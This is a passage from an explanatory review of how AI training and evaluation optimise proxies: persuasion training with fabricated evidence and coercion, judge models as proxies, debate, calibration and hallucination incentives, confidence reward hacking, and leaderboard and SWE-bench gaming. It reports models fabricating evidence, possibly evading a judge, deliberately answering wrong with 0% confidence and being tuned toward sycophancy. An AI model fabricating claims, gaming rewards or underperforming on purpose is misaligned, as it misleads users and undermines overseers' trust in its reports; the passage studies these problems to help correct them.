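| Qwen3-8B, rules and GPT-5.4-mini examples | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The models still became more persuasive, but by much less than when trained on belief alone, which had raised the persuasive effect by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. The comparison is approximate because the belief-only runs used a prompt without the list of rules. With both the examples and the penalty, the two small models reached a balance between persuasion and honesty similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

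The penalty reduced coercive tactics more than it reduced distortions of the facts, possibly because it depended on whether a game contained any fabrication, not on how many. The first invented claim incurred a penalty of 0.3 and further ones added nothing, so a prosecutor that had already used one false witness would lose nothing by adding a false document. Penalising each fabricated claim might work better, but Wei and colleagues did not test this.

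The penalty is also a proxy. The same AI model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the forbidden tactics in the final results. A prosecutor could have improved its results partly by learning to phrase forbidden tactics in ways that this judge missed. Researchers in natural language processing reviewed the judge's verdicts on 30 games, including some from models trained with the penalty, and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. This agreement is reassuring, but the sample was small and the reviewers saw the judge's verdicts before giving their own.

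Because some fabrications looked like honest errors, Wei and colleagues also tried teaching the models to recognise fabrications. During reinforcement learning, they added a second task in which the model labelled statements about a case as true or false. The false statements included the models' own fabrications and real evidence with one detail changed. The true ones included paraphrases, so that the model couldn't tell true from false by style or length.

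The models learned to identify fabrications almost perfectly, but they used forbidden tactics about as often as models without the extra training. Training with penalties reduced forbidden tactics but did not make the models much better at spotting fabrications. The extra task rewarded the model for giving the right label when asked. The main reward still depended on convincing the juror, and it did not reward the model for applying its new skill to its own arguments.

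### Whether falsehood itself persuades

The experiments give conflicting evidence about why accuracy falls. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims. When they told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims.

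The instruction to fabricate was a weak test because it added only about one extra false claim for every 40 claims, on average. The comparison across conditions covers far more data, but it is correlational.

Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found that distortion was associated with larger changes in belief. They analysed 8,800 games played under different prompts, some of which allowed only one of the 42 tactics. For each tactic, they compared the juror's final belief in games with and without it, after adjusting for average differences between cases and between set-ups. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and fabrication were among the tactics most strongly associated with a convinced juror. Some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument, were also positively associated with one, so there were honest ways to earn the reward.

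These findings may be compatible. A model that argues about taxes or immigration has a practically unlimited supply of real facts, so it can add to its case without inventing anything. The Old Bailey prosecutor has only a short list of facts, and once it has used the strongest, it can add new evidence only by making it up. Wei and colleagues did not adjust for the total number of claims, so the fabrications may have worked because they were specific additional evidence, which a trusting juror would accept whether or not it was true. An experiment that kept the number of claims constant and varied how many were false would help to settle this.

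If inaccuracy is only a by-product of optimising for persuasion, developers could check each claim before the model sends it and replace the false ones with true ones, losing little persuasiveness. But if false claims persuade better because the truth is less convenient, correcting them would make the model less persuasive, and a developer under commercial pressure may not want to accept that.

### When persuasion helps people reach the truth

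Persuasive models can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI that argued against it with evidence. The conversations weakened these beliefs, and the effect lasted for months.

A more recent experiment had a similar result for economics. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, asked 2,144 Americans to talk to GPT-4.1 about a misconception they held on economic policy. The conversation made their views more accurate. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced the correction by 28%.

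In both experiments, the researchers decided beforehand which belief was false and had the model target it. This works only where somebody already knows the answer. Debate is a method meant for cases where the judge doesn't know it. Two models defend opposing answers and criticise each other's arguments, and the judge picks a winner. Each model's reward depends on persuading the judge, as in the Old Bailey game, but its opponent has an incentive to expose any false claim.

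The judge is right whenever the model with the correct answer wins. If training makes both sides equally more persuasive, the judge's accuracy stays the same. It improves only if persuasive skill helps the correct side more, for example because true claims are easier to support with evidence and false ones are easier to refute.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between models helped judges choose correct answers. They used the QuALITY reading questions, which also appeared in the RLHF experiments, and showed the passage only to the debaters. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. When the researchers optimised the debaters to be more persuasive, without telling them which answers were correct, the judges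 became more accurate.

Unlike the other experiments, this one had an opponent who could challenge invented claims. El and Zou's models also competed, but they wrote rival messages for the same product or candidate, and neither could point out what the other had made up. The Old Bailey prosecutor had no opponent. A defence lawyer with a copy of the evidence could have told the juror that there was no video.

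In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate with AI judges on a wider range of tasks and found a smaller benefit than earlier work had. Judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They also did better than judges who answered directly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, as in the reading task, but the results of this comparison were mixed on other tasks. Stronger debaters again made the judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier studies.

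## Confidence as the target

"Confidence" can mean how sure people become of a claim, which the persuasion experiments measured, or how likely a system says its own answer is to be right. If tax software marks some recommendations as 90% certain, an expert can test that figure by counting how many of them comply with the law. A client's confidence can also depend on how a recommendation is written, so one marked 60% in fluent prose may be more convincing than a bare 90%.

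Training a system to make its readers confident amounts to training it to persuade. Developers can check the system's own stated confidence against outcomes, which makes it seem a safer target, but training can exploit weaknesses in the scores they use for this check.

### Measuring calibration

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this with an analogy from the statistician A. P. Dawid. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage.

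The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort answers into groups with similar stated confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a system gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The first group has a gap of 0.15 and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

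A system can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. In the example, 69 of the 100 answers are right. If the system attached "69%" to every answer, its ECE would fall to zero, but users couldn't tell which answers to trust. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) therefore also report AUROC in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. AUROC, the score from the sleeper-agent test, here measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The system that always states 69% would score 50%, the same as guessing.

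The results also depend on how confidence is measured. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three methods: calculating the probability the model assigns to its own words, asking it to state its confidence as a number, and sampling several answers to see how often they agree. A model can sound certain while its probabilities are spread over several answers.

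### The incentive to guess

Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trace them first to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. Under idealised assumptions, they prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

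Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in these cases, but the usual way of grading models discourages it. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" always scores 0. A guess never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average if it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model believes about the possible answers.

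"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where an AI judge rates replies to real users from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might earn a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors could earn a 5 or 6.

OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

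| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. It leads because accuracy doesn't penalise wrong answers. With a penalty of just 0.05 points for each one, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 20.7 per 100 questions and o4-mini 20.25.

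Accuracy is objective, but it is a flawed proxy because it scores a confident falsehood the same as an honest admission of ignorance. This is true even if these scores contain no marking errors.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, within each question, how sure it should be before it answers. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

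p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) An answer that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. The table gives the expected score for other cases.

| Chance of being right | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
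|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

School exams have long used penalties of this kind, and so have some tests for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt them, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if most of the scores they care about still reward guessing. They also want each question to state the penalty, so that a single model can adapt and do best at every level. A hidden penalty favours a cautious model if it happens to be high and a bold one if it is low.

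Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. They call questions that state their scoring "open rubric" and test the idea on real models. They first reran the SimpleQA comparison. Without instructions about scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and o4-mini stayed at about 20%.

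GPT-5-mini had therefore lost the first comparison because it abstained more, not because it knew less. It had declined to answer 63.2% of the questions, but declined only 1.5% with the new instruction. The extra answers raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 55.9. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so most of its earlier abstentions had been sensible.

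In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether different kinds of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. They tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of late 2025. Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without the method and then with it.

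| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

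The method reduced every model's errors but made them all look worse on ordinary accuracy. It made them all look better when the scoring was stated, partly because the method itself changed. A model told always to guess used its second look to pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The small gains in the fourth column therefore don't show that abstaining is compatible with accuracy.

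Stating the penalty improved all four models' scores even without the method. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. They answered less often as the penalty rose, but still overestimated their chances of being right.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. A model could learn to obey stated penalties and still guess freely when nobody mentions them. Their evidence concerns which models a benchmark favours, and they did not measure how many of today's hallucinations come from developers chasing accuracy scores. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA, so the incentive to maximise accuracy doesn't always determine what developers release.

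### How training changes confidence

Reinforcement learning often uses the same right-or-wrong grading. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics this way and tracked its confidence on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy also rose, but not enough to justify that confidence. A version of the ECE that counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

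Here the training achieved its stated goal, but calibration got worse because the reward did not account for it. The reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on right answers. A model that has learned to be fully confident on its training problems may be just as confident on a new problem that it gets wrong. OpenAI had seen a similar change in GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

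There is only weak evidence that training a model to agree with users also harms its calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with a bonus for expressing certainty. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the fine-tuned model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so the results don't support the "collapse" in the paper's title.

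Sahoo suggests that the effect was small because the model resisted the training. Before training, the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sample conversations. The test may also have missed some of the effect, because it used the probabilities the model assigned to options A to D, while the bonus rewarded confident wording. The model could have learned to sound more certain without those probabilities changing.

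Sahoo then used 200 of the questions to fit a mathematical correction to each model's probabilities, and tested it on the other 800. The sycophantic model's ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.042. A comparison model trained on ordinary trivia questions ended at 0.037, and Sahoo takes the difference as a sign of lasting damage. But the original model ended at 0.060, worse than either.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

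If rewarding correctness alone makes models overconfident, one remedy is to reward accurate confidence as well. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Stating 100% gives 0.30, and stating 50% gives 0.25.

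The Brier score is a proper scoring rule because stating the true probability always gives the best expected score. The payments to evaluators in the RLHF programming experiment did not have this property.

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for knowing whether its answer is right but gives no credit for answering correctly. A model that writes "Unknown" with 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score every time. Tan, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their datasets (*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, 2026). They call this confidence reward hacking.

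They then worked out which rewards avoid the problem. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A reward that a model can't game in this way has to meet three conditions:

- f(c) rises with c, and g(c) falls. High confidence pays more when the answer is right and costs more when it is wrong.
- For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected reward p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c) is highest when c = p. This is the proper scoring condition.
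- When the model states its true probability, its expected reward rises with p. It therefore always gains by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The Brier score alone fails the third condition. Adding 1 point for a right answer can fix this, but only if the Brier score isn't weighted too heavily. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus k times the Brier score. If a model states its true probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − k·p(1 − p). With k = 1, this equals p², which rises with p. With k = 2, it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.3, an honest attempt then has an expected reward of −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0.

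Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on questions about several source texts, after removing two of the texts at random to make some questions harder. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier score, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
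| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With k = 2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts for a model that gives up when its chances are poor. A developer who checked only calibration might miss this, because a model that fails on purpose and reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. The effect varied with the data, from almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems to nearly zero accuracy on a harder set.

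The three conditions are closely related to the thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A model could take their test at every threshold t at once, answering where t is below its stated confidence c and abstaining elsewhere. Tan and colleagues prove that the weighted sum of its scores is a reward the model can't game, whatever the weights. If the weight is 2(1 − t), for example, the total is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the reward with k = 1.

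Removing the incentive to fail on purpose doesn't guarantee that training goes well. Ma and colleagues found that the k = 1 reward improved calibration but left Qwen3-8B less accurate than training on correctness alone. They argue that accuracy and calibration conflict while a model is overconfident. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so updates that favour them also raise confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, the drop in accuracy from this reward was mostly small, at one or two percentage points on the harder mathematics set. But another reward that met all three conditions cut accuracy on the easiest of those problems from 53% to 33%.

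Ma and colleagues therefore separate the two rewards. One applies only to the words of the reasoning and answer, and the other only to the words that state the confidence. The second reward also depends on how many of the model's attempts at the same question were right. If three of eight attempts succeed, 37.5% is a more informative target than the 0 or 1 from any one of them. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the model was as accurate as with ordinary training, and its ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

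A model with uniform confidence can still have a low ECE. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three open models and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 50%, though many were wrong. They then trained Qwen3-8B with the k = 1 reward. Its ECE improved, but its AUROC did not. The few confidence values it used most had moved closer to its average accuracy, but they did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

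Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces, so a model that almost never states 30% confidence has almost no chance to learn that 30% would have been a good estimate. Wang and colleagues therefore first fine-tune the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence evenly. With this step, five training methods all produced better calibration and separation of right from wrong answers, with similar accuracy.

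These experiments used models with at most about 8 billion parameters, and mostly questions with a single checkable answer. For advice or open-ended writing, developers would first need a way to judge whether an answer was right, and errors in that judgement would carry over into the model's confidence.

### Readers' reliance on explanations

Stated confidence is useful only if it affects when people follow a system and when they overrule it. Most systems also explain their recommendations, and an explanation can make a reader more confident whether or not the recommendation is right.

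Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people. Some participants judged whether a person described in census data earned more than a certain income, and others judged whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction. The rest also saw an explanation by GPT-4o, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

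The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reliance rose, but the increase over showing the AI's prediction alone was statistically significant only for neutral explanations. The increase was smaller for the persuasive style and smaller still for the extreme one, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

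In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed right ones more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to spot errors. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some groups more. That could explain why accuracy stayed level. If a system is right 70% of the time, and people follow 3 percentage points more of its right predictions and 7 points more of its wrong ones, the first change adds 2.1 points of accuracy and the second removes 2.1.

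Participants also rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 7. Explanations made no clear difference to how closely these ratings tracked accuracy. The task was unusually favourable to careful judgement because immediate feedback let people learn how often GPT-4o was wrong. Someone who takes an AI's advice on a pension or a medical symptom may not find out for years whether the advice was right.

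Explanations did help in a more recent experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Half saw only the combined advice, and the other half also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. Within each half, some people also received plain-language explanations.

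Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether the two separate assessments agreed or disagreed. Agreement therefore gave no information about whether the advice was right. Participants still followed the advice more, right or wrong, when they could see that the assessments agreed. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions.

Explanations improved the accuracy of people's decisions, whether or not they saw the separate assessments. But Mishra and colleagues attribute this to people following the advice more often, not to better detection of errors. When advice is right 75% of the time, following it more often can be enough to improve accuracy. If people follow 8 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong advice, they gain 6 points of accuracy from the right advice and lose 2 from the wrong advice. The same explanations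 would make decisions worse if the system were right less than half the time.

The experiment may be a little unfair to its participants, because in many real systems agreement between independent sources of evidence does make a conclusion more likely to be right, and nobody had told them that it didn't here. Their ignoring the disagreements is harder to defend, since they could have taken them as a reason to look more closely. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, explaining the conflict, and stating what it means for the system's reliability.

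Telling people how uncertain a prediction is may work better than arguing for it. In an earlier experiment, published in 2024 and using the same two datasets, Marusich and others found that people made better decisions when they saw a prediction with information about its uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone.

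## Public leaderboards and benchmarks

Developers can optimise a proxy without training on it. For example, a company can build several versions of a model, compare them on a public leaderboard and release the one that scores highest. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of answers.

### From votes to ratings

Academic researchers started Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking of chatbots, in 2023. It later became LMArena and then Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the one they prefer or declare a tie. By June 2026, Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*.

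Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies most reward models. Beating a strong opponent raises a score more than beating a weak one. Arena uses a scale borrowed from chess, on which the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400)).

A model that leads another by 10 points wins about 51% of the votes between them. With a 50-point lead it wins about 57%, and with a 100-point lead about 64%. The leading models have similar scores. In the week of 16–22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *AI model weekly ranking* (2026). By the formula, users would prefer Gemini to Claude in about 53% of direct comparisons. Only 2 points separated seventh place from tenth, so chance can move a model several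 places.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million Arena comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some companies tested many private versions of a model before release. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and none from academic labs. The companies could see how each version scored, but the public saw scores only for the versions that companies released. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

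Part of the gain from this practice is luck. If a company tests 27 equally good variants, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points (roughly the error after 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents), the highest scorer will on average appear about 20 points better than it is. If the variants also differ in true strength, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner will on average score about 28 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will reflect true strength.

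| Variants tested | Winner's lead if all are equally good | Winner's lead if they differ | Real part of that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 22 | 11 |
| 27 | 20 | 28 | 14 |
| 50 | 22 | 32 | 16 |

The real part of the lead is a real ability to win votes, which may or may not come from better answers.

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. A summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. In a published reply, Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. The objection is fair, because the simulated gain depends almost entirely on that choice.

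They also ran two tests on the site. In the first, they submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points in each direction, overlap. Chance could easily produce a 17-point gap, but a company that can choose to publish the higher score benefits from that random variation. In the second test, two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them, and this larger gap is less likely to be due to chance alone.

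Arena estimates that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain fades as new votes come in. The estimate is plausible, since the arithmetic behind the table gives about 14 points. Arena is also right that the gain fades. If the winner of the 27 variants collects another 1,200 votes after release, its score will be 10 points too high instead of 20, and after 10,800 new votes the error will be only 2 points. But companies announce their rankings on launch day, when the error is largest.

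Fresh votes also do not reduce the incentive to build models to rank well. Arena first responded publicly by saying that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison found this disappointing because it did not address the fact that a company could submit dozens of models and release whichever scored highest.

The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was an "unstated policy". LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had published rules in March 2024 that let companies test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately. But in its reply, Arena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that companies could test multiple variants, which suggests the existing rules had not made this clear.

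Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each company to a few private variants at a time, such as three. Arena did neither. In September 2025 it began marking privately tested models' scores as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena's April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allow multiple private variants. Arena now also shows the best and worst rank each model could plausibly hold given the margins of error. These changes address lucky scores fairly well, but companies can still select variants for whatever qualities win votes.

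### Training on voters' prompts

Private testing also gives developers data. A company that serves its own models receives every prompt Arena sends to them, while developers whose models run on other companies' servers could often request only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while the 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%.

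Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of its statistics, not the 8.8% it said the paper claimed. Most of the gap arises because the paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

Last month's prompts are useful because many of them recur. Of the prompts Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B and chose the better one. For comparison, they also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

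| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a knowledge test, stayed about level. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be quite different. The flat MMLU score is good evidence that the model did not become more knowledgeable, but a model can become more helpful in conversation without learning new facts. To show that the whole gain was overfitting, the researchers would have needed to test conversation with prompts from outside Arena.

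### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models and announced that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the leaderboard, which put it second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers then noticed in the fine print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). The public could download only a different version, which ranked 32nd according to the blog post *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*.

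Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a model customised for human preference, and promised to tighten its rules. Its current rules require a company that lists a model before its public release to confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. Meta's spokesperson replied that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants". Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained the models on benchmark test sets, and attributed their uneven quality to software that still needed stabilising.

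Yann LeCun, as he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He may not have known this first-hand, since The Decoder's report on the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, says he had had almost no part in the company's language models since the first Llama.

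Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. The Decoder noted that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. A journalist who read the comparisons for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was baffled that users kept preferring wordy and often incorrect answers. This is one person's impression rather than a count of errors, but it is consistent with the RLHF experiments, in which people approved more wrong answers after training.

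### Controlling for style

Arena had already tried to separate presentation from content. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley-Terry calculation: the length of an answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For length alone, the calculation becomes

log-odds that A wins = (A's strength − B's strength) + c × (A's length − B's length) / (A's length + B's length),

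where the log-odds are the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's. The votes themselves determine c, which measures how much voters like length. Suppose that c is 1, and that model A writes 300 words where model B writes 200. The length term is then 0.2, which is enough on its own for A to win 55% of the votes. If A does win 55%, style control attributes the whole advantage to length and gives the two models equal scores.

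Length mattered far more than the other features. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

Arena later added emoji and tone to the calculation, using an AI model to classify the tone of each answer. The experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers had also beaten neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

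Style control relies on correlations, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may correlate with quality. A worked explanation of a maths problem is longer than a bare answer and often better, so the correction can remove credit that a model deserved. It can also miss features that nobody thought to include. In May 2026, Arena corrected for two more biases in a new source of votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation (Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*). Style-controlled scores are now the default view of the text leaderboard, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. This reduces the reward for padding an answer, but a regression on style cannot measure whether the answer is true.

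### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Benchmarks with automatic tests don't depend on voters' tastes. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that nothing else has broken. A solution counts only if it passes them all.

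Many of the original SWE-bench problems were vague or had unfair tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of them and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. Companies soon reported their scores on it with almost every major release. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would stop reporting these scores, for two reasons.

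The tests still rejected some correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the description didn't ask for. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical routine, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three faults.

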